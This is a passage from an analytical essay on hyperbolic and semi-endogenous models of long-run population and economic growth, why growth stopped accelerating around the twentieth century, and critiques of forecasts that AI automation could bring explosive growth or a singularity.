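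The test would also have to treat true output as unknown. It would model each published estimate as the true value multiplied by an error, with larger errors for older dates and correlated errors where one author guessed the values for several dates. The probability of the data would then be an average over all the histories that could have produced the estimates. The Kalman filter, a standard method, can calculate this average for the jump model once the jump date is fixed, but the hyperbolic model would probably need simulation.

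A Bayesian would penalise complexity by averaging the probability each model gives the data over all the values its constants might plausibly have had. A model with a free jump date must be averaged over many possible dates, which lowers its score unless the data clearly favour one. The last step would be to fit both models to data up to some year and compare their forecasts for the next century. Roodman did this for his own model, but not for a rival.

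Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this for the long-run record. Kremer and Roodman tested acceleration against constant growth, and Hanson compared squared errors. Garfinkel found that, from 5000 BCE to shortly before the Industrial Revolution, an exponential fits population better than a hyperbola with B = 1. Christiano expects Roodman's model to beat a series of exponentials on Chinese population data, but he has not published the calculation.

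Economists do make such comparisons with modern data. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compared a model in which productivity rises by a constant percentage with one in which it rises by a constant amount. The data favoured the constant-amount model even when it started with a low probability. That model corresponds to a B of −1 for productivity in the growth equation, so productivity's growth rate falls as its level rises. The result concerns modern growth and does not show whether the earlier acceleration was a trend or a jump.

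## When and why did growth leave the curve?

World population and output are far larger than they were sixty years ago, but both now grow more slowly. When growth stopped accelerating depends on the measure:

| Measure | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Births per woman in rich countries | A lasting fall began | Late 1800s |
| Income per person in frontier economies | Growth stopped speeding up | About 1900 |
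| World population | Growth peaked at about 2.3% a year | 1963 |
| World output | Growth peaked at about 5% a year | 1960s |
| 1 divided by world population | The plot visibly bent away from a straight line | About 2000 |

### Why the dates differ

Women in England had about five children each in the 1870s and about two by the 1930s. Family size fell similarly in much of north-western Europe and North America, and had begun to fall in France about a century earlier. These declines did little to slow world population growth, because most people lived elsewhere. After 1945, vaccines, antibiotics and mosquito control cut death rates in Asia, Africa and Latin America well before parents there began having fewer children. World population growth was therefore still rising about eighty years after births began to fall in the rich countries.

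StatisticsTimes' *world population* (2025), which draws on United Nations data, puts peak population growth at 2.28% in 1963, but the date is imprecise. FRED's *Population, Total for World*, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's table of World Bank counts, shows growth between 2.0% and 2.2% in every year from 1962 to 1972. Growth from 1960 to 1961 was only 1.4%, largely because of the famine in China, which makes the rise to 1963 look steeper. Growth stayed near its maximum for about a decade, so it is unsurprising that some authors date the change to 1966 and others to 1970.

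Income per person at the frontier stopped accelerating long before world output did. On Maddison's figures, American income per person grew 1.3% a year from 1820 to 1870 and 1.8% from 1870 to 1913. Since then, its average growth over long periods has stayed within about half a percentage point of 2%. World output kept accelerating, apart from an interruption during the two world wars and the Depression, because poorer countries were catching up. Japan's income per person grew about 8% a year between 1950 and 1973, as Japanese firms could adopt existing machines and methods from elsewhere.

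World output growth peaked when this catch-up coincided with the fastest population growth in history. Maddison estimates that output grew 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973, with income per person growing 2.9% and population 1.9%. From 1973 to 2001, output grew only 3.1% a year, with income per person growing 1.4% and population 1.6%. Slower population growth accounts for only about a sixth of the drop. The rest came from slower growth in income per person, as Japan and western Europe used up the easy gains from catching up, oil prices rose and productivity growth slowed in the rich countries. But none of this explains why growth at the frontier had stopped accelerating seventy years earlier.

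The plot of 1/N, where N is population, had been flattening for decades by 2000, although it seems to change last. Its steepness is the growth rate divided by N. With N in billions, 1/N fell by about 0.06 in the 1960s, 0.037 in the 1980s and 0.018 per decade between 2000 and 2020. Yakovenko's fitted straight line falls by 0.038 per decade. Until about 1980, the plot fell faster than this line and was approaching it. It has been moving away since, but the gap took another twenty years to become obvious.

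### The latest figures

*World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the UN's newest revision as of October 2026, gives a world population of 8.2 billion in 2024 and a fertility rate of 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% in its 2013 projections.

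Fertility is already close to the replacement level of about 2.1, but the population will keep growing for decades because so many people are young. The UN attributes 79% of the increase it expects by 2054 to this age structure. The population grew by about 0.84% in 2025, little more than a third of its peak rate.

Other forecasters expect a higher or lower peak than the UN does. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2025) puts it later and higher, at 10.9 billion in 2098. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect 9.0 billion in 2056, according to *新研究* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News). They estimate world fertility at about 2.2 or lower, and think it may have fallen below replacement in 2026, which they say has never happened before, even during wars and pandemics. The replacement level for the whole world is slightly above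 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries. The economists also find that fertility is still falling in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of stabilising in any of them.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world output to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock*. Roodman's preferred fit implies growth of about 8% a year at the current level of output.

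### Extra output no longer becomes extra people

In the theory behind hyperbolic growth, more people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people. The demographic transition, the change from high to low birth and death rates, broke the last link. Better-off families in a Malthusian economy raised more surviving children, but richer societies today generally have fewer children, and more than half of all countries have fertility below 2.1 births per woman.

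In Roodman's figures, output grew nearly 14-fold between 1950 and 2019, while population tripled. Most of the extra output went into higher incomes. If all of it had gone into supporting more people at 1950 living standards, the world would have had about 35 billion people in 2019.

Birth rates also have a biological limit, so incomes must rise once technology improves faster than people can multiply. This limit is part of Scott Alexander's account in his 2019 Slate Star Codex essay *1960*, which draws heavily on a conversation with Paul Christiano. In Alexander's telling, England began to escape the Malthusian trap around 1650, when its population and incomes started to rise together. The world economy's doubling time nevertheless kept shrinking, on a trend that pointed to a singularity in the early twenty-first century. Then, around 1960, people began having fewer children than they could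 afford to raise. Population left its hyperbola, so the supply of new inventors stopped accelerating and the doubling times stopped shrinking, which Alexander describes as the singularity being "cancelled".

He expected output to follow population only roughly, because most inventions come from a few rich countries whose populations levelled off earlier, and because a growing share of people become researchers. But fewer births can't explain why economic growth stopped accelerating around 1960, since a drop in births in 1965 would hardly have affected invention before the late 1980s. Most of the slowdown after 1973 also came from slower growth in income per person, rather than in population.

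The mechanism explains the departure from the curve better if the departure is dated earlier. Rich countries did most of the world's research, and their birth rates began to fall in the late nineteenth century. By the early twentieth century, their growing wealth no longer produced a matching increase in the number of potential inventors, which fits the levelling-off of growth at the frontier reasonably well. On this view, the feedback had already stopped working in rich countries, and catch-up growth elsewhere hid the change in the world totals until the 1960s.

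### Steady growth from a growing number of researchers

Breaking the feedback explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why growth at the frontier then stayed so steady. The usual explanation is semi-endogenous growth, a theory that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. It uses the general equation for technology that Kremer borrowed from him, with the number of researchers, R, in place of the whole population:

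dA/dt = g × R^ψ × A^φ

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = g × R^ψ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and the growth rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at ψ times n, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers, and the bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of technology. So

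steady growth rate of A = ψ × n / (1−φ)

In this theory, growth comes from research, and its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. A government that moves more people into research permanently improves technology but speeds up growth only for a while, because the share of people doing research cannot rise forever. Eventually the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population.

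In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), Jones combined an equation of this kind with a model of family decisions. Parents want both goods and children, and raising children takes time. When people are close to subsistence, higher income means more births and fewer deaths. When wages are high, time spent on children costs more in lost earnings, so parents choose to have fewer. Population growth therefore first rises with income and then falls. The model covers population and income per person from 25,000 BCE, and Roodman thinks it goes further in matching historical data than any other model built to reproduce the Industrial Revolution.

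A much simpler calculation shows how one equation for technology can produce both acceleration and steady growth. It uses Kremer's constants, φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2, sets labour's exponent in production, α, to two-thirds, and treats researchers as a fixed share of the population.

With these constants, growth before the transition is strictly hyperbolic, as in Kremer's simple model. Each doubling of technology raises both population and the growth rate eightfold.

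After the transition, doubling technology no longer adds people, but it still multiplies the bottom of the fraction by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. On its own, this would cut technology's growth rate by about a third. To keep that rate constant, the number of researchers must rise by 41% in the time technology takes to double. If population grows 1% a year, this takes about 35 years, which is also how long technology takes to double at 2% a year. Technology growth therefore settles at 2% a year. Income per person grows slightly more slowly, at about 1.7%, because a growing population shares a fixed amount of land.

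The constants are the same in both periods. Only the response of population to output has changed, and in Jones's model it changes gradually as people get richer. (The match with modern growth is not a test of the theory, because Kremer chose φ and ψ to produce it.)

Jones could not reproduce the Industrial Revolution with the feedback between people and ideas alone. He also needed better institutions for innovation, such as property rights, which he represented as a rise in the share of output that goes to inventors. In his simulations, this rise was arguably the most important factor in the transition to modern growth. His model therefore gives some support both to Garfinkel's view that the Industrial Revolution involved a one-off change and to the idea of a long acceleration.

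### What happens if the population stops growing?

In the steady-growth formula, growth falls to zero when n is zero. This doesn't mean that progress stops. With a constant number of researchers, technology keeps improving, but each percentage gain takes longer than the last. If technology starts out growing at a rate g₀, its growth rate t years later is

g₀ / (1 + (1−φ) × g₀ × t)

Technology still improves without limit, though ever more slowly.

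In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones examined what happens if the population shrinks instead. Economists had usually assumed a stable or growing population, though fertility in rich countries was already below replacement. If the number of researchers falls at a constant percentage rate, the total amount of research they will ever do is finite. Technology then approaches a ceiling, and living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero, an outcome Jones called the "Empty Planet". He also found that a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate could get trapped in this outcome, even if it then adopts the best possible policies.

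The height of the ceiling depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The table shows results from the equation for technology with two pairs of constants, starting from growth of 2% a year. The first pair is Kremer's, and the second uses the φ implied by Bloom and colleagues' study of modern American research.

| | φ = 0.4, ψ = 1.2 | φ = −2.1, ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth after a century with a constant number of researchers | 0.9% a year | 0.3% a year |
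| Ceiling on technology if the number of researchers falls 1% a year | 3.2 times today's level | 1.9 times today's level |

A population with about 1.6 births per woman would eventually shrink by roughly 1% a year. Italy, Spain, South Korea and China are all below 1.4, according to the United Nations.

These figures are not forecasts. The share of people who do research could keep rising for a long time while the population falls, especially if poorer countries train more scientists. The calculation also assumes that only people do research, and AI may change that.

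### Why did American growth stay steady?

American history fits this theory poorly. Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell fourfold, from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If researchers had remained a fixed share of the population and the country had relied on its own ideas, long-run growth in technology should also have fallen fourfold. Yet income per person has grown fairly steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year.

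Defenders of the theory can reply that neither condition held. A much larger share of people now do research. Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4.3% a year, several times as fast as the population. Workers also became much better educated, which raises output directly and probably makes researchers more productive. In a 2002 paper, Charles Jones attributed about 80% of American growth between 1950 and 1993 to rising education and research intensity, and less than 20% to the growth of world population.

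The United States also uses ideas from other countries, so the relevant n is the growth in the number of researchers in all the countries that contribute to the frontier. This group has expanded to include Japan, South Korea and China. The formula also describes only the very long run. Technology growth can take decades to adjust after population growth slows.

These replies are enough to defend the theory, but they make the steadiness of American growth look like a coincidence. Research effort and education had to rise at just the right pace to offset slower population growth, and the theory doesn't explain why they would. They also can't keep rising at this pace. If 1% of workers did research and their share grew 3% a year, everyone would be a researcher in about 150 years. The theory therefore predicts that growth at the frontier will eventually slow, unless the supply of researchers can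 grow in some other way.

Roodman considers population growth a sensible candidate for the ultimate source of steady growth, but he thinks economists have no explanation for steady growth as natural as the one for acceleration. So he finds it hard to rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from accelerating growth, or the start of a lasting slowdown. He may give the first possibility too much weight. The acceleration depended on extra output leading to more people, and the evidence that it no longer does is much better than any evidence about ancient growth rates.

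### A hyperbola that ends in a peak

Yakovenko has made the most detailed recent attempt to fit both the acceleration and the slowdown. He divides the last twelve thousand years into a period of slow growth, a period of hyperbolic growth and a final period in which the curve levels off.

For the slow period, he adds a constant to the usual equation:

growth rate of N = 1/T + N/C

When the population is small, the constant 1/T dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As N increases, the second term dominates and the curve becomes a hyperbola. Yakovenko finds nearly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, followed by a gradual acceleration until about 1700. If growth had stayed on this curve, the world would have about 0.8 billion people today, and the curve would reach infinity only in 3130.

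In the body of the paper, T is 2,800 years, which means initial growth of about 0.036% a year. The abstract gives 2,080 years, as does the abstract of the published version on Yakovenko's page *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*. The 2,800-year figure is almost certainly correct, because C should equal T times another of his constants, 0.39 billion people, and only that figure gives the C he reports.

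Around 1693, growth switches to a second curve of the same type. This curve soon becomes almost a pure hyperbola, with population N equal to 263 billion divided by the years left until 2030. Since C is about a quarter of its earlier value, a population of the same size now adds about four times as many people each year. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in a nearly straight line with population, by about 18 parts per million per additional billion people. He expects annual emissions to peak in 2030 as well.

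This correlation is weak evidence about the cause of the switch, because both series rise slowly at first and then steeply. The date is also a problem, because in 1693 hardly anyone outside Britain relied on coal and the first practical steam engine was almost twenty years away. Heavy use of fossil fuels could help explain rapid growth in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but not a change that began before 1700.

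To avoid infinity, Yakovenko replaces the years remaining, 2030 − t, with a quantity that never reaches zero:

N = 263 / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

with N in billions. Long before 2030, the 32² makes almost no difference. In 2030 the population reaches a maximum of 263/32, or about 8.2 billion (he gives 8.23), and then falls as quickly as it rose. By 2062 it would be down to 5.8 billion, the same as the formula gives for 1998.

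The predicted peak was already too low when the paper appeared in 2025. According to StatisticsTimes, the UN figure for 1 July 2025 was 8.232 billion, which matched that peak five years early. Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank counts, which are slightly lower, and Trading Economics' *World* lists the 2024 count as 8.142 billion. But DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) puts the yearly increase at 69 million, and at that pace the World Bank's count would also have passed 8.23 billion before the end of 2025.

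The date of the peak looks wrong too. His formula implies growth of about 0.5% in 2025, but the actual rate is more than 0.8% and would have to fall to zero within five years for his date to be right. The predicted decline, from 8.23 to 5.8 billion, is even less plausible. That is a loss of 29% in 32 years, while the United Nations expects the 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked to lose only 14% over thirty years, and most other countries are still growing.

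Yakovenko replies that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. He also notes that the UN has been moving its expected peak closer to the present, and he may well be right that this will continue. But even the peak that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick predict comes 26 years after his and is about 0.8 billion higher.

The 2030 date depends heavily on how he rounds off the curve. He acknowledges that singularity dates of 2040 or 2050 fit the data up to 2000 decently, but rejects them because his square-root formula then cannot match the later data. A different formula could give a different date. He also rejects Kapitza's levelling-off curve because its yearly increase peaks at the singularity date, while the actual increase peaked well before 2030. That is a fair objection to Kapitza, but it doesn't show that the population itself must peak in 2030.

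In his formula, the slowdown also comes too late, with population growth peaking in 1998 at about 1.6% a year. The actual rate peaked 35 years earlier at 2.3% and had fallen to about 1.4% by 1998. The fit still looks good because, like the 1960 one, it matches population levels instead of growth rates.

Yakovenko attributes the slowdown to a limit on how fast a population can grow, not directly to birth rates. He measures growth by the time a population would take to increase by a factor of e (about 2.7) at its current rate. On a hyperbola, this growth time shrinks to zero. He argues that it can't become much shorter than a human life, just as patterns in a turbulent fluid break down at very small scales, and his formula sets the minimum at 64 years. But the world's growth time was only about 44 years in 1963, and the United Nations expects the populations of nine countries and areas, including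 Niger and Somalia, to double between 2024 and 2054, which implies a growth time of about 43 years or less.

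## Do the fits imply a coming singularity?

Some people who say that a singularity is coming mean that output will become infinite. Others mean that growth will become explosive, usually defined as at least 30% a year. A much weaker claim is that growth is less stable than two centuries of steady progress suggest. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, and people often use an argument for one to support another.

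### Nobody expects infinite output

Roodman points out that infinite output would break the laws of physics. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines models of AI systems that improve AI. He isn't sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will reach infinity. People who use these models expect them to fail at some point before the singularity, and Roodman gives three reasons why his own model must.

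First, reinvestment takes time. His equation lets output raise growth instantly, but factories take months to build and inventions take years to spread. This simplification matters little when growth is 1% a year, but it might matter a lot at 1% an hour. If growth instead happens in discrete steps, output is still finite after any finite number of steps.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) studies models in which new things arise by combining old ones. If any pair of existing elements can produce a new one, the yearly increase is proportional to the square of their number, which in continuous time gives a strictly hyperbolic curve. A version that advances in discrete time steps has no singularity and can be run past the date at which the continuous curve becomes infinite.

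This is a smaller concession than it sounds. Suppose output grew 7% in 2019, as Roodman's preferred constants imply, and then compounded only once a year, with a B of 0.55 and no shocks. Annual growth would pass 30% in 2041, 100% in 2047 and 600% in 2050, when output would be about 4,000 times its 2019 level.

Ord calls the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop the generation time. He argues that if it can't fall below some minimum, there is no singularity, however much each round adds. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers running on computers whose speed they keep doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that six months, so the computers' speed would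 become infinite after four years. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely in practice, in which case growth would speed up for a while and then settle at a new, faster exponential rate.

The historical loop between people and ideas could not have produced a true singularity even if birth rates had never fallen, because each cycle takes at least the time needed to raise an inventor, about twenty years.

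Ord also confirms that we can't tell from a finite stretch of data whether a singularity lies ahead unless we already know the form of the equation, a point that came up with Lee's model.

Roodman's second reason is that people change how they invest. In his many-factor model, they keep reinvesting by the same rules however rich they become. This assumption matters little in a model that stabilizes, but it is hard to believe of people whose incomes double every year.

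The third is that energy and natural resources are finite. Roodman added resource depletion to the many-factor simulation that had exploded around 1800. In the new version, natural resources renew by 0.1% a year, but each unit of output destroys a hundredth of a unit of resources. Resources accumulate while output is low, and the takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier. As output begins to explode, resources plummet and output falls to zero.

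The collapse comes with little warning because resources have an exponent of only 0.1 in the production equation. Losing 99% of them cuts output by only 37%, so the economy keeps consuming them almost to the end. In reality, scarce resources would become expensive and people would start to conserve them, and Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic. But the simulation shows that an accelerating model need not end in infinity, so the infinities in the simplest models are not a reason to reject the whole class.

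Davidson similarly argues that a growth model can be useful up to some point, just as Newton's mechanics works well at lower speeds but fails near the speed of light. This is fair, but the analogy doesn't show where that point is, and the growth equation may already have passed it.

Johansen and Sornette read a singularity as a sign of a coming change of regime. Bellina and colleagues reject this because the equations contain nothing about the limits that would slow growth, so the date at which they become infinite doesn't indicate when those limits will take effect. They also warn that the date depends heavily on the last observation, and cite von Foerster's remark about Charlemagne and Napoleon. They seem to have misread the remark, treating the 300 and 30 years as the time left until the singularity instead of as errors in the predicted date. The revisions to Roodman's date nevertheless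 confirm their warning.

### The forecast for the 2020s

Explosive growth is physically possible, at least for a while, so the fits are worth testing as forecasts. Davidson used Roodman's model to estimate when world output will first grow by 30% in a year. The median was 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. But the model's median predicted growth for 2020 was already about 7%, because the equation doesn't account for recent growth rates.

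According to the International Monetary Fund, world output fell by about 3% in 2020, rose by more than 6% in 2021, and has grown by 3% to 4% a year since. Including the forecast of 3.1% for 2026, growth since 2020 averages just under 3% a year, which makes output in 2026 about 22% higher than in 2019. On the fitted curve, it would be about 80% higher. The pandemic explains only a little of the gap, because growth since 2022 has averaged about 3.4%, less than half of what the curve implies.

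Under the model, this shortfall is bad luck. The random shocks are so large that output had about a one in six chance of doing this badly between 2019 and 2026, by a rough calculation from the fitted constants. But the four previous observations were also low, and shortfalls that persist for decades are a reason to suspect the model.

Davidson therefore adjusted the model to start from realistic growth. The table compares his results with a smooth curve with B = 0.55 and no shocks. On such a curve, growth takes (1/g − 1/0.30) / B years to reach 30%, where g is growth in 2020.

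| Growth in 2020 | Median date of 30% growth in Davidson's simulations | Date on the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (unadjusted) | 2043 | 2040 |
| 3.5% | about 2075 | 2066 |
| 2% | 2110 or later | 2105 |

(In his report, Davidson puts the delay for 3.5% at about 40 years, which would make the date nearer 2083. For 2%, one method gave 2110 and another gave dates between 2120 and 2140.)

Halving the starting growth rate more than doubles the wait, because growth on a hyperbola rises more slowly when it is low. On the smooth curve, growth takes 65 years to rise from 2% to 7%, and only another 20 to reach 30%. The unadjusted model starts at 7%, so it skips the slowest part of the rise.

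The 3.5% row is the fairer comparison, since world output grew at that average rate over the previous twenty years. The 2% figure is growth in income per person in frontier economies, which leaves out population growth and catch-up growth in poorer countries. Davidson gives the adjusted model more weight than the original, at least if we ignore economic theory and look only at the growth record. He doesn't claim that the adjusted model is better, and it would overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow.

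The adjustment changes only the date, because the adjusted model still assumes that the growth rate doubles whenever output rises about 3.5-fold. Output rose almost 14-fold between 1950 and 2019, so the growth rate should have more than quadrupled. Instead, it is lower now than in the 1950s. The forecast of 30% growth in 2075 thus relies on a relationship that has not held for seventy years.

### Why the date keeps moving away

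*How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, a forum post about what the model implies for "transformative AI" (TAI), compares its predicted date to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away. The equation explains why. The time left until the singularity is 1 / (B × the growth rate that the equation implies at the current level of output). If output grows at exactly that rate, the wait gets one year shorter every year. If it grows more slowly, then each year the wait shrinks by only

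actual growth / implied growth

of a year. When the equation implies 7% and output grows 3%, a year of waiting brings the singularity only about five months closer, so its date slips by seven months. If growth stayed at 3% forever, the remaining wait would halve every 42 years and never reach zero.

Refitting the model to new data delays the date further. With constants fitted to data up to 2000, the model would have predicted an explosion around 2039 or 2040 based on output in 2019. The refitted model predicted 2047, because the disappointing growth had also lowered the estimate of B. Given actual growth since 2019, the 2019 constants now imply an explosion in about 25 years, around 2051, before any further refitting.

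The post recommends moving the forecast well past the model's date and making it more uncertain, because the world could at any time enter a period of faster growth than the model predicts, as it did in the nineteenth century. This advice is sensible, but a forecaster who follows it relies more on judgement than on the fit.

### Could AI restore the lost link?

A better response is to ask why the forecast failed. Davidson concludes that we shouldn't trust models like Roodman's while more output no longer leads to more people, but that AI could restore this link.

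Davidson imagines robots that can do any job a person can do, at lower cost. People could then use output to build more workers, including researchers. More ideas would lead to more output, more output to more AI systems, and more AI systems to more ideas. This is the same feedback loop as before, except that output produces more machines instead of more children. Davidson argues that if the loop accelerated growth before, we should expect it to do so again by default.

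The economic argument can also be made without data from ancient history. Growth accelerates if doubling every input that can be bought with output would more than double output. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, which implies that doubling research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25%.

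Today, we can turn output into more machines and buildings but not more people. With a typical exponent of about one-third for capital and 0.32 for research, doubling both multiplies output by 2^(0.33 + 0.32), or about 1.6, so growth doesn't accelerate. If machines could do all the work, the exponent for capital would rise to about 1. The same doubling would then multiply output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5, and growth would be hyperbolic. Any capital exponent above 0.68 would be enough for this.

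Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth doesn't require acceleration. Suppose that technology stands still and doubling both workers and machines exactly doubles output. If a digital worker costs $15,000, and people save and invest at least a fifth of output, the economy could still grow by more than 30% a year. It would grow at a constant rate, with no singularity. (The $15,000 comes from 2023 hardware prices and a very uncertain estimate of how much computation a human brain does.)

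They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn that the forecast relies on economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Davidson's estimate in 2021 was about 30%.

Recent papers look more closely at the part of the loop in which AI improves AI. Ord explains the standard approach. The number of AI researchers is the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. If we put this into the general equation for technology from the earlier sections, we get

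growth rate of A = g × C^ψ × A^(ψ + φ − 1)

With computing power held constant, this is the familiar growth equation with B = ψ + φ − 1. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, ψ is 1 and B is φ. For the American economy as a whole, φ is about −2.1, so progress would slow. But Davidson cites φ estimates of about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, which would make progress accelerate strongly.

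*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in AI efficiency to population growth, because they let the same computers run more AI researchers. Without these gains, the number of researchers would be fixed and progress would slow, as in semi-endogenous growth theory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a loop in which better AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more computing power. This loop is closer to the historical one.

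Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine both kinds of feedback loop. In their model, growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

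The six-year figure comes from equations that leave out some of the things that would slow a real explosion. One is Ord's minimum generation time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* identifies another. The standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are, but in practice research can be divided into only so many useful tasks at once. Epoch AI still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

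### What the historical fits add to the AI argument

The fits provide a precedent for a feedback loop accelerating growth. From at least 1500, growth sped up a great deal while more output still led to more people and ideas, and it stopped speeding up once that was no longer true. This makes it easier to believe that a similar loop could accelerate growth again. The precedent would be stronger if we had good evidence that growth also accelerated during the farming era.

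The growth record can't predict when the feedback loop will return. Roodman's equation assumes that the loop has always operated, so its dates can't predict when AI will restart it. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of a draft of Davidson's report, the economist Anton Korinek agrees that the growth record can't predict when transformative AI will arrive. To forecast that from economic data, we would need a measurable trend in how easily machines can replace labour, and he saw no clear sign of one when he wrote the review.

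The historical constants are also a poor guide to how fast growth would rise once the loop was working. If the loop restarted with world growth at 3% and a B of 0.55, growth would take about 55 years to reach 30%. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues reaches a singularity in six years. One reason the pace could differ is that people take two decades to raise and educate, while software takes very little time to copy. The estimate of B reflects better schools, changing institutions and a rising share of people in research, as well as population growth.

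The AI argument therefore depends only loosely on the fits. Someone who thinks Kremer's theory is wrong about ancient history can still accept the calculations for AI, because those calculations use modern estimates of production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu say they would find the basic argument persuasive even if the theory were wrong about ancient history. If AI can't replace most human work, even a perfect fit to the past wouldn't make explosive growth likely.

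### Objections to using the past this way

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, another review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones thinks 30% growth is very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise has some precedent. Jones objects that the ratio depends almost entirely on how slow early growth was. If it was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite, but nobody would conclude that infinite growth is possible. Jones argues that we can be confident growth has risen by about three percentage points, but that a rise of nearly thirty would be very different.

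He also notes that growth of 30% a year would raise incomes roughly 700-fold in 25 years, which he rounds up to 1,000. American incomes today are only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation, so a single generation would have to achieve several times the rise in living standards over all of human history.

In reply, Davidson imagines two economists in 1600. One notes that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, so another tenfold rise is possible. The other answers that growth has risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% would be absurd because the economy would double in 25 years. The first economist was right. To avoid absurdly large ratios, Davidson would count only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output.

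He also argues that enormous growth needn't depend on unimaginable new products. If everyone lived like people who now spend $1 million a year, world output per person would rise about 100-fold. Reaching that level in 18 years would take growth of about 30% a year.

The example of 1600 is a good argument against ruling out 30% growth merely because it has never happened. It is much weaker as evidence for such growth, because Davidson chose a date just before a large acceleration. An economist making the same argument in 1960 could also have pointed to a more than tenfold rise in growth, but growth then fell. Jones is right that the record contains no growth anywhere near 30%, so most of the case for it has to rest on what AI can do.

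Korinek compares the fits to extrapolating the size of animals. Life consisted of single cells for billions of years, then larger organisms appeared, and eventually dinosaurs, so maximum size seemed to be growing superexponentially. If that trend had continued, there would be infinitely large animals by now. Korinek argues that we don't understand the processes behind such trends well enough to know how long they will last, and that the acceleration of the last few millennia may even be the combined result of several unrelated processes. He gives some weight to continued exponential growth, some to superexponential growth, and a significant amount to neither pattern continuing.

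The dinosaur objection is a very good one against a bare extrapolation like the 2047 date. The AI argument is less vulnerable to it because it includes a mechanism: more researchers produce more technology, which can pay for more researchers, whereas bigger dinosaurs didn't make it easier to evolve still bigger ones. We also know roughly why the historical trend stopped. Korinek himself takes seriously the possibility of a period of superexponential growth if output becomes able to buy everything that matters for production.

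Korinek also questions whether world output would reflect such a change. Gross world product (GWP) measures what people consume and invest in. AI systems could build a fast-growing economy that mostly supplies other AI systems, while human consumption grows slowly or even falls as energy becomes more expensive. He considers this one of his central scenarios. A forecast of 30% growth in GWP could therefore fail even if AI had transformed the world.

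The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data, in a paper that Davidson discusses. He proposed seven tests based on measures such as productivity, wages and capital's share of income. Five showed no movement towards explosive growth. The other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would arrive only around 2100. Davidson accepts this as evidence against an explosion before about 2040, but not against one later in the century. The data ended in 2014, so they provide little evidence about the effects of current AI systems. It is also unclear how much warning such broad statistics would give. Nordhaus tested for a process already under way, but under the AI argument explosive growth could start fairly suddenly.

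The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the forecasts of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu follow trivially from their assumptions. If returns to what output can buy are slightly below the critical value, growth eventually slows, and if they are slightly above it, output accelerates toward infinity. With full automation, Erdil and Besiroglu's exponents add up to about 1.32, well above the critical value of 1, so this sensitivity is a less serious problem for their forecast. The critique is stronger against the assumption of full automation, because the forecasts depend almost entirely on it and the historical fits provide no evidence for it.

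The philosopher David Thorstad objects more generally that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, especially since ideas tend to get harder to find. The models allow for that tendency, so it doesn't refute them on its own. But he is right that the claim needs strong evidence, and a fit that predicted 7% growth in the 2020s doesn't provide much.

### Is growth less stable than it looks?

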